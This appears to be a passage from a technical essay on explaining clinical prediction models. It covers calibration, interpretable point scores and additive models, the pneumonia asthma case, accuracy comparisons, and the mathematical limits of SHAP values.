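A related method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. The developer uses past cases with known diagnoses to decide how large the sets must be to include the right answer for, say, at least 90% of new patients. A set with one diagnosis suggests that the model can clearly tell it from the alternatives, while a set with four is a reason to order more tests. A hospital could also send all cases above a certain level of uncertainty to a specialist.

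These measures are still averages, but over smaller groups. A model that gave every patient the hospital's overall sepsis rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless, so a model must also distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A conformal method with 90% coverage overall may have much lower coverage for patients with a rare disease. Both guarantees can also fail when patients or hospital practices change. In the invented ward-code example, the model could be well calibrated until the hospital began putting stable patients in intensive-care beds, and would then greatly overestimate their risk.

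A tested probability is still more useful than an attribution for deciding how far to trust a prediction, because a hospital can check the probability against its patients' outcomes. An attribution could help when the doctor knows something that is not in the model's inputs. For the earlier patient on steroids, a faithful attribution would alert the doctor to the problem. A calibrated risk of 40% would be correct on average for patients with the same inputs, but too high for that patient. The manufacturer could publish separate results for people on steroids, but not for every circumstance a doctor might know about.

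## The case for requiring models that can be read directly

If the model were simple enough to read, the doctor whose patient takes steroids could see from its list of inputs that it ignores medication, and would not need an attribution. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the same point about COMPAS, a secret risk score that American courts consult in bail and parole decisions. The score does not consider the seriousness of the current offence, and many judges may not know that.

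Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to rely on interpretable models, whose explanations are faithful because they are the model's own calculations. She thinks no single definition of "interpretable" fits every field, but developers usually make a model interpretable by restricting its form, for instance by limiting the number of inputs or requiring the predicted risk to rise with age.

### The proposed rule

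Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would let companies sell the black box but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) is stricter in tone and would allow black boxes for such decisions only where "absolutely necessary".

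The rule's effect would depend on how often a readable model can match a black box's accuracy. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy, and reports never finding a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. The main example is COMPAS, a criminal-justice model that uses more than 130 factors. Three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well in one Florida county. But Rudin adds that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, so the example is good evidence against paying for a secret model but weaker evidence that simple models can match complex ones.

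### Point scores

A point score awards whole points for a few facts about the patient and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have devised hundreds of them by hand. An algorithm can do the same job by looking for the points b₁ to b_p, each a whole number from −10 to 10, that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of inputs with non-zero points),

where xᵢⱼ is the value of input j for past patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if that patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first part measures how badly the score fits the n past patients. The second adds a penalty of λ for every input, so a larger λ produces a shorter score. Whole numbers make the search slow. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is quicker but tends to lose accuracy, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand.

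*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) presents a score of this kind that uses 15 variables to predict the risk of death in intensive care. A total of 25 points means a 1.1% risk, and 46 points means 8.6%. The paper reports that such scores perform as well as black boxes. A doctor could also check the sum by hand.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model uses curves instead of points:

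g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p).

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, E[y] is its probability p, and g converts p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline, and each curve f shows how much one input adds to or subtracts from the log odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) also allow terms for pairs of inputs, which people can read as small heat maps. Their algorithm fits the single curves first, then ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining error. In a model of deaths from pneumonia, the algorithm kept ten of 1,035 pairs.

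The age curve in that model is easy to read. It is flat at about −0.27 from age 18 to 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.20. If every other term is zero, adding the age term gives a total of −2.47 for a 40-year-old and −1.85 for an 86-year-old. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the total, converts these to risks of 7.8% and 13.6%.

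The curve also jumps slightly at 67. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement changed people's activity or health insurance, but they can't rule out chance or the influence of other variables. They expect boosted trees to contain similar jumps that nobody notices.

### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that London cites comes from an American project of the mid-1990s. Its researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

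Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because these patients usually went straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek help sooner. A hospital that trusted the rule and sent asthma patients home would have withheld the care that kept them alive.

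The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what else was wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received intensive treatment, which would lead the networks to underestimate their risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients and accepted the lower accuracy. That model also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

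Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, patterns the original researchers had not noticed. An expert can delete or redraw such a term without changing the others. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the old neural network had probably learned the pattern for chest pain too.

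This case is a harder problem for supporters of performance testing than the sepsis model is. External validation on past records would probably not have revealed the fault, because other hospitals also treat asthma patients intensively. The faulty model would have scored better on those records than a corrected one. A prospective trial could have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after patients had been harmed.

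Reading the model also has limits. Doctors recognised the rule as dangerous because they knew about asthma, but they might overlook a similar error in an obscure laboratory value. Deleting the term doesn't reveal the true risk for untreated patients, because the records contain few such patients. If developers remove asthma and retrain the model, part of the pattern may return through related inputs such as wheezing.

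### Readable networks for images

Curves and points do not work for raw images because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Prototype networks and concept-bottleneck networks therefore keep the lower layers of an ordinary neural network and make only the last steps readable.

A prototype network stores parts of training images that are typical of each class. For a new image, it measures how similar each part is to the stored examples, adds up the weighted similarities for each class, and picks the class with the highest total. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes a version for mammograms from Barnett, Rudin and colleagues. Radiologists had outlined the edges of lumps in some of the training images, and the training penalised the network for using other parts of the image. A user can see which stored edge resembles the patient's and how strongly that similarity affected the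 result.

A concept-bottleneck network first estimates named findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space on a knee X-ray. A simple formula then calculates the diagnosis from those findings alone, so a doctor who doesn't see a bone spur the network reported can correct that entry and get a new result. The doctor still can't see how the network recognised the spur. If the network passes the formula a detailed score instead of a yes or no, the score may also carry information unrelated to spurs.

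### Accuracy on patient records

Caruana and colleagues compared readable models with black boxes on pneumonia deaths and on hospital readmissions within 30 days. The figures are AUCs.

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
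| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best readable model came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. Logistic regression did clearly worse on readmission, so a study that uses it as the only readable model can exaggerate how much predictive performance is lost by requiring interpretability.

Black boxes have improved since then. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance that can make predictions from a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (2026) ranked 99 methods on 51 datasets, and a model called Kumo-Tabular came first, winning about 95% of its comparisons. This win rate doesn't measure the margins, which may be small.

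Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight tabular foundation models on 171 datasets, eight of them clinical. The best model beat tuned boosted trees even after they replaced half of its main layers with a single linear step. Across the models, that replacement lowered the median AUC by at most 0.002. Much of the models' complexity is therefore unnecessary, which fits Rudin's view, but the simplified models still cannot be read directly.

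Results on clinical data are closer than the rankings suggest. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports AUCs for logistic regression and TabPFN, a well-known foundation model, on nine clinical classification tasks. On eight, their AUCs differed by at most 0.016, with logistic regression slightly ahead on two. On the ninth, a kidney dataset, logistic regression scored 0.688 and TabPFN 0.818, so a hospital that chose logistic regression for its readability would lose a lot of accuracy on that task.

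An additive model might have narrowed that gap, but the evidence is mixed. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) found that a partly readable network beat fully readable models on nearly all the datasets tested.

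Several studies of single conditions compare logistic regression with XGBoost, a black-box method that builds boosted trees. XGBoost often has a large lead on its training data and a smaller one on other data. In *Interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of deep vein thrombosis*, XGBoost scored 0.924 and logistic regression 0.76 on the training data, but the scores were 0.843 and 0.815 on test data, with overlapping margins of error. In *Development and external validation of a prediction model for 90-day readmission*, which followed elderly patients with lung and heart disease, XGBoost scored higher at the main centre (0.964 to 0.895) but lower on outside patients (0.808 to 0.825). *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* found that XGBoost gained little over logistic regression with the same eight inputs.

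In some studies, however, machine-learning models scored higher than regression. *Multicenter machine learning prediction of postoperative heart failure in elderly patients* reports 0.92 for XGBoost and 0.862 for logistic regression in external validation. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on a complication of stomach cancer surgery, reports pooled scores of 0.846 for two machine-learning models and 0.775 for four regression models, but the difference could be due to chance.

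Rudin explains the many near-ties by the "Rashomon set", all the models whose accuracy is close to the best. Limited data often allow many different models to fit about equally well, and if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that noise in the process that generates the data makes a large set likely, and that policymakers could therefore require interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions. This argument is plausible for readmissions, which depend on many things that no record contains, but it gives less reason to expect a simple model for detecting a collapsed lung, which a good X-ray usually shows clearly.

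### Images, signals and text

Grote accepts that deep networks greatly surpass other designs on standard image and language tests. The mammography network's AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes that nobody knows how it compares with an unrestricted network. Rudin reports that prototype networks roughly matched the networks they came from, but illustrates this with bird photographs. BagNets, another partly readable design, adds up evidence from small patches of an image and came close to the leading networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. All these results date from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the best medical image models of 2026.

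Readable models can use images and text once a person or another model has converted them into named findings. The pneumonia data included lung collapse as seen on an X-ray, and the readmission data included summaries of doctors' notes. A heart trace can enter a point score as a heart rate, though this leaves out everything else in the signal. If a black box does the conversion, people can read only the steps that follow, and conversion is all that a product like Lunit INSIGHT CXR does.

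### How people can misread a readable model

A curve can be faithful to the model and still mislead its reader. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, meaning staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A doctor who did not know this would mistake the curve in that range for a finding about normal hearts, though no data supported it. Caruana and colleagues discovered this fault in the data only because the curve looked odd.

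Correlated inputs cause a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose a model uses blood levels of urea (u) and creatinine (c), both of which rise when the kidneys fail, on scales that make them equal in nearly every patient. The formulas 2u + 2c, 4u and 5u − c then give almost identical predictions. Creatinine raises the predicted risk in the first, has no effect in the second and appears protective in the third. Each formula describes its model correctly, but none shows what creatinine does to patients. The formulas also give different predictions for a patient with internal bleeding, which can raise urea alone. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input can change the curves for other inputs for this reason, and that their models show correlations rather than causes. Rudin similarly distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. The problem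 therefore undermines any use of the weights as medical reasons, although they still describe the model faithfully.

Size also limits how readable a model is. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by their effect on a given patient, for whom often fewer than 100 matter. Räz, a philosopher, says additive models have only "a certain degree of interpretability". User studies suggest that even small models can overwhelm people who are looking for errors.

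Prototypes depend on a measure of similarity that the network has learned. Grote notes that deep networks tend to rely on texture more than shape. A mammography network might therefore match two lumps because they are similarly grainy, while the radiologist assumes it compared their spiky edges. Grote also asks whether building the display into the last layers makes it any more faithful than adding it on top. Rudin can reply that the similarities determine the prediction, whereas a heat map from a separate method does not, but a user still has to guess what the network counts as similar.

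Grote nevertheless defends interpretability by design, but does not argue that models should always be simple. A regression or a small decision tree is unlikely to replace a deep network that performs extremely well, so Grote favours hybrids such as the mammography network. Grote would also accept a model that performs somewhat less well if its behaviour were better understood and more stable between hospitals. However, simple models are not always stable. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model was a logistic regression, and its accuracy varied widely between hospitals.

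### Who would have to prove what

Under Rudin's strict rule, a company could sell a black box only if no transparent model did the job equally well. The company cannot prove that no such model exists. It can only show that it tried to build one and failed, and it has little reason to try hard. Trying one method would not be enough, because different methods do best on different datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable classification methods on 79 datasets and found no consistent winner, and no reliable way to predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best.

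Rudin suggests treating the sale of a black box as false advertising if an equally accurate readable model exists. Rivals and academics would then have a reason to look for one, but they would need patient data, which the company or its partner hospitals usually control.

Regulators would also have to define "equally well". In the readmission study of elderly patients, the black box did better than the readable model at the main centre but worse elsewhere, so its legality would depend on the choice of test data. The number of patients matters too, because in a small test the margins of error around two models' results will nearly always overlap. A company that has to prove its black box is better will usually fail such a test, as will a challenger that has to prove the readable model is as good.

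*Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* found that LASSO, a weighted sum that drops unhelpful inputs, performed comparably to XGBoost. The researchers still chose XGBoost, partly because it handles missing values better and partly because SHAP could explain its predictions. The strict rule would probably have forbidden that choice, provided LASSO kept few enough inputs for a person to read. The researchers also chose XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.871, over a combined model with an AUC of 0.888, so accuracy was not their only concern.

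Readable models take more work to build, and companies can hardly charge per prediction for a score that anyone can copy. Rudin thinks that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision, and proposes lump-sum payments for models that developers release to the public. Rudin concedes that too broad a rule could drive companies away from useful work. The weaker version of the rule carries less of that risk, because a company would only have to publish the accuracy of its best readable model next to that of its black box. A hospital buying a coronary risk model could then see that the two perform alike and ask the vendor to justify the extra complexity.

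## What SHAP values do and do not say about a prediction

One study of coronary risk preferred XGBoost partly because SHAP could explain its predictions. A patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that patient and its average prediction, but each individual value is harder to interpret. A doctor who sees +0.2 next to blood pressure may think the predicted risk would fall by 0.2 if the pressure were normal, but this is often wrong.

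### Averaging over every order

SHAP values are based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. Suppose the members join one at a time, and each is credited with the rise in earnings when they arrive. That rise depends on who is already there, so Shapley's rule gives each member their average credit over every possible joining order.

In a prediction model, the members are the d inputs and the earnings are the prediction. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known. An input i that joins S adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The inputs can join in d! orders. In |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! of these, exactly the members of S come before i, since they can arrive in any order among themselves, and so can the inputs that come after i. The average contribution is therefore

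φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 for the set of both others.

Only this rule satisfies all of the following conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between v with all inputs known and v with none.
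- Symmetry: two inputs that always add the same amount get the same value.
- Dummy: an input that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two others, each input's value is the sum of its values in those two.

Additivity is the least obvious of these. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and dummy. It suits models that add up separate effects but is harder to justify when inputs change each other's effects.

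### From game theory to risk scores

Several researchers had already applied Shapley's rule to prediction models when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. They defined v(S) as the model's average output for cases that share this patient's values on the inputs in S. With no inputs known, v is the overall average, and with all of them known, it is the patient's prediction f(x). Efficiency then gives

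f(x) = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that no other attribution of this additive form has three properties they considered desirable. The values must add up to the prediction, and a missing input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its value must not fall. The proof establishes how to divide the total once v is fixed, but it does not justify their choice of v, which is the subject of most later criticism.

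Exact calculation is rarely practical. A model with 66 inputs, like version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, has 2⁶⁶ sets of inputs, or about 74 billion billion. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, therefore tries a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear regression to the resulting predictions. The weight of a set with s inputs is

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four inputs, sets of one or three get a weight of 1/4 and sets of two get 1/8. If the regression included every set, its coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. Faster methods exist for particular kinds of model. Tree SHAP, for example, can use the number of training cases that reached each end point of a decision tree.

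Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP software usually fills the gap with values from other patients, runs the model on each combination and averages the results.

### When two inputs act together

Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients with poor kidney function. A model predicts the risk of a complication as

risk = 0.1 + 0.6AB,

where A is 1 for patients who take the drug, B is 1 for patients with poor kidney function, and both are otherwise 0. Half of the patients take the drug and half have poor kidney function, independently of each other. For a patient with both, the values of v are:

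| Known inputs | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Drug only | 0.40 |
| Kidney function only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.70 |

The drug raises the prediction by 0.15 if it is added first and by 0.30 if it is added after kidney function, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.225. Kidney function has the same SHAP value, and the two add up to 0.45, the difference between the prediction of 0.70 and the baseline of 0.25.

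Yet changing A to 0 would lower the prediction by 0.60, from 0.70 to 0.10, and so would changing B alone. No attribution could match both drops, because they total 1.20 and the values must add up to 0.45. A doctor who read the drug's SHAP value as the effect of stopping the drug would underestimate the change in the prediction by more than half.

The error can also go the other way. Another patient takes the drug but has healthy kidneys, so the prediction is 0.10. The drug still gets +0.075, the average of the 0.15 it adds when kidney function is unknown and the 0 it adds when kidney function is known. Healthy kidneys get −0.225. The drug is therefore listed as raising this patient's risk, although the prediction would still be 0.10 without it.

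A SHAP value can mislead even when a model has only one input. Kumar and colleagues describe a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, while the average score is 0, so the SHAP value is +2. Any change in x would lower this person's score, but they might conclude from the positive SHAP value that a higher x would raise it. Potassium also has a best level in the middle, since both low and high levels are dangerous.

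In another of their examples, the model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, and SHAP gives every input an equal share of the output. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each input gets about 6.7, even though one is ten times as large as another.

### When two inputs carry the same information

Now suppose that the model predicts a risk of 0.1 + 0.4A, half of the patients have A, and B always equals A. The model never uses B. For a patient with both, the prediction is 0.50 and the average is 0.30, so SHAP has to divide 0.20 between A and B. The split depends on how v is defined when only B is known.

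Interventional SHAP fills in A from all patients, regardless of B. Knowing B leaves the average prediction at 0.30, so A gets 0.2 and B gets 0. Conditional SHAP fills in A only from patients who have B, all of whom also have A, so knowing B raises the average prediction to 0.50. Whichever input is added first contributes 0.2 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each input 0.1.

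Interventional SHAP is therefore the better guide to what the model computes. If an interventional value is calculated exactly and is not zero, the model must use that input somewhere. In the ward-code example, interventional SHAP would give all the credit to the code and expose the shortcut, while conditional SHAP would give some of the credit to blood pressure.

The formulas for urea (u) and creatinine (c) in the previous section show the same difference. For a patient one unit above average on both, the values are:

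| Model | Interventional: urea, creatinine | Conditional: urea, creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| 2u + 2c | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 4u | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 5u − c | 5, −1 | 2, 2 |

The interventional values reveal how the models differ, while the conditional values reflect only that urea and creatinine rise together.

However, interventional SHAP has a serious weakness: it mixes inputs from different people, creating patients who could not exist. To calculate what B contributes when it comes first, the software must pair B with the absence of A, a combination no patient has. This is harmless here because the model ignores B. But if a model uses height, weight and body mass index (BMI), the software will combine one person's height and weight with another person's BMI. The model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary, yet they still affect the explanation.

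Slack and others, whose work Kumar and colleagues cite, exploited this weakness. They built models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial combinations that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair. A manufacturer could do the same to hide its model's reliance on a patient's race.

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible patients but requires a second model of how the inputs are related. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) names this as a disadvantage, and any error in the second model will carry over to the explanation. The results also depend on how many times the analyst includes the same information. Suppose the hospital in the drug example records kidney function twice, as B and as an identical entry C. For the patient with both risk factors, the drug's conditional value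 rises from 0.225 to 0.25, while B and C get 0.10 each. The drug now looks two and a half times as important as either kidney entry, although no prediction has changed.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, but their general-purpose method estimates it by assuming the inputs are independent, which in practice gives interventional values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that this approximation is the right concept and that attempts to improve it are mistaken. Two hospitals could therefore both report "SHAP values" for the same patient and model but mean different things.

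### The defenders' reply

Lundberg and Lee, with Chen and Janizek, responded to some of these criticisms in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They accept that interventional and conditional SHAP differ but deny that this is a fundamental flaw. They recommend the interventional version for explaining a particular model and the conditional version for learning about the world from data.

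They tested the first recommendation on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by SHAP value and, in that order, set each one to its average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But the model was a logistic regression, so the test is weak evidence about models with interactions like the one between the drug and the kidneys.

For the second recommendation, they used gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes. They had fitted the model with LASSO, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it helped that conditional SHAP spreads credit among correlated genes.

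Chen and colleagues also trained a model on data from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional SHAP gave some of the credit to BMI, which the model did not use. They suggest this could help detect when a model relies indirectly on a characteristic its developers left out, such as race, but concede that a simple check of correlations could do the same.

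This reply is convincing about which version to use. A patient entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", as the EU's Court of Justice put it, needs the interventional version. But the reply does not solve the problem of impossible patients, and it does not change the result in the drug example, where the inputs are independent and both versions give 0.225.

### The choice of comparison group

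A SHAP value is always relative to a reference group, so it can change even when the model, the patient and the prediction stay the same. If the reference group in the drug example contained only patients from a kidney clinic, half of whom took the drug, the average prediction would be 0.40 instead of 0.25. The patient with both risk factors would still have a prediction of 0.70, but the drug would get 0.30 and kidney function would get 0, because everyone in the group has poor kidney function.

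In an example that Padmanabhan and colleagues take from a heart disease dataset, one patient's SHAP values add up to −0.19, including −0.15 for the type of chest pain and +0.14 for part of the heart trace. Their figures imply an average risk of about 53% and a risk of about 34% for this patient. The patient's 34% is low for the dataset, in which about half the people had heart disease, but high for someone at a routine check-up. If the reference group came from general practice, the same patient's SHAP values would add up to a positive number.

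They warn that the average patient may not be typical of clinical practice, and advise against using SHAP to compare patients from different subgroups. Kumar and colleagues add that there may be no patient with the average prediction. If half of a model's predictions are 5% and half are 95%, SHAP explains why each patient's predicted risk differs from 50%, which the model never predicts for anyone. A doctor would probably rather know why this patient's risk is higher than that of a similar patient who went home.

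### Why a SHAP value is not a treatment target

A SHAP value alone is not enough to decide on a treatment. The drug example shows that the value may differ from the change in the prediction when the input changes. Even if the two were equal, a lower prediction would not mean that the patient was better off.

For the pneumonia model, SHAP could correctly assign asthma a negative value. That value would be faithful to the model but dangerous as a guide to treatment. Padmanabhan and colleagues likewise warn that an input with a high SHAP value may be only a proxy for an unmeasured cause.

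A causal claim requires evidence from outside the model, such as a trial or an analysis that accounts for why some patients received a treatment, and SHAP does not use such evidence. Kumar and colleagues note that some variants let an analyst specify which inputs cause others and assign credit accordingly. But the explanation then depends on the analyst's assumptions as well as the model, so analysts who disagree about the disease could get different values.

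### Relevant inputs with a value of zero

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that SHAP can give credit to the wrong inputs even when the calculation is exact. They look for the smallest sets of inputs that guarantee the prediction when fixed at the patient's values. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets and irrelevant otherwise.

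*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a model with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is 1. If the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant.

SHAP gives the opposite impression. The model's average output is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1.25 when only the second is known, and 1 when only the first or both are known. Learning the first input raises the average by 0.25 if the second is still unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if the second is already known, so its SHAP value, the mean of the two changes, is 0. Learning the second input raises the average by 0.5 if the first is still unknown and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

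*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one by Shapley value, however many inputs there are. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant input can get a value of zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) discusses the possible objection that such examples are too small to represent real models. Létoffé and colleagues have since described models with continuous inputs and outputs that have the same problem, though these too were built to demonstrate it.

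The strength of the criticism depends on which question the explanation is meant to answer. SHAP divides the gap between the patient's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, and the second input affects that average. Marques-Silva and Huang ask what guarantees the prediction for this patient. A doctor could want to know either, but might well assume, wrongly, that a value of zero means the input played no part. In the drug example, too, the drug has a SHAP value of +0.075 for the patient with healthy kidneys, although it is irrelevant by Marques-Silva and Huang's definition.

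*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes all these flaws to the choice of v and proposes a different one, where v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this v, Shapley's formula gives 1 to the first input in the small example and 0 to the second. For the patient with healthy kidneys, it gives 1 to kidney function and 0 to the drug.

The corrected scores are always zero for irrelevant inputs and positive for relevant ones. But they are no longer in units of risk and do not show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction, both of which doctors may want to know. Proving that a set of inputs guarantees a prediction is very slow for complex models, so a program called nuSHAP checks only a sample of cases. Its guarantee may therefore not hold for a patient outside the sample.

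Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked inputs from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, scoring their overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on one small dataset but at most 0.53 on nine of the others, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. The choice of v therefore often matters in practice, but the comparison does not show which ranking is more useful, since the two methods measure different things.

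### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, without further assumptions about the model, a SHAP value cannot even show how the model would respond to a small change in an input.

Suppose a model predicts risk from a patient's potassium level alone. If it predicts a 20% risk for one patient and its average prediction is 10%, the SHAP value for potassium must be +10 percentage points, the difference between the two. But the curve of risk against potassium could be rising, falling or flat at the patient's level, as long as it passes through 20% there and averages 10% overall. The SHAP value is the same in each case, so nobody can work out the slope from it.

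The main theorem extends this to many inputs. It applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness: the values add up to the gap between the prediction and the average.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate curves, each input's value depends only on its own curve.

SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that the next section covers.

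The theorem requires two conditions. First, the reference group must include values outside the range of small changes being considered, which is nearly always true. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model near the patient, such as "risk rises with potassium" and "risk falls with potassium". Let the specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first description, that this person recognises it. Let the sensitivity be the same for the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

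specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

No way of reading SHAP values is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss in two common uses of SHAP. One is deciding whether a person should raise or lower an input to get a better result. The other is checking whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

This is a worst-case result. It covers every model that a flexible method could represent, and training may rarely produce the troublesome ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For both uses, SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, such as measuring the slope directly, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but no better on images. None of the datasets was medical and none of the models was an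 ensemble of trees, so the results may not apply to a product like the sepsis model.

The theorem does not rule out every use of SHAP. For a linear model, the interventional value is the input's weight multiplied by the patient's distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the weight. The theorem also does not show that SHAP is wrong in how it divides the gap between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. It supports the recommendation by Padmanabhan and colleagues to use SHAP for showing which inputs moved a patient's prediction away from the average, and other plots for showing how risk changes with an input.

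As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the input and running the model again, which the Court of Justice also suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test ten inputs for a response to small changes, if the model's output never changes faster than its inputs. The test would produce no false alarms and would find more than 90% of real responses. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and some combinations may again describe impossible patients.

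### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Researchers often average the size of SHAP values over many patients to rank inputs for the model as a whole. These rankings can be unstable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking method can simultaneously match each individual model, give the same ranking when developers retrain the model, and always place one input above the other.

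Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying more on urea and the other on creatinine, so a ranking of the two inputs that stays the same across runs must be wrong about one of the models. If two inputs are interchangeable, their order will flip in half of all retrainings. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

They propose training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP values, which reduces the flips to below 1%. Interchangeable inputs are then tied. The average is useful to a researcher who wants to know which measurements matter for a disease, but a hospital uses one model, and the average does not describe how that model works.

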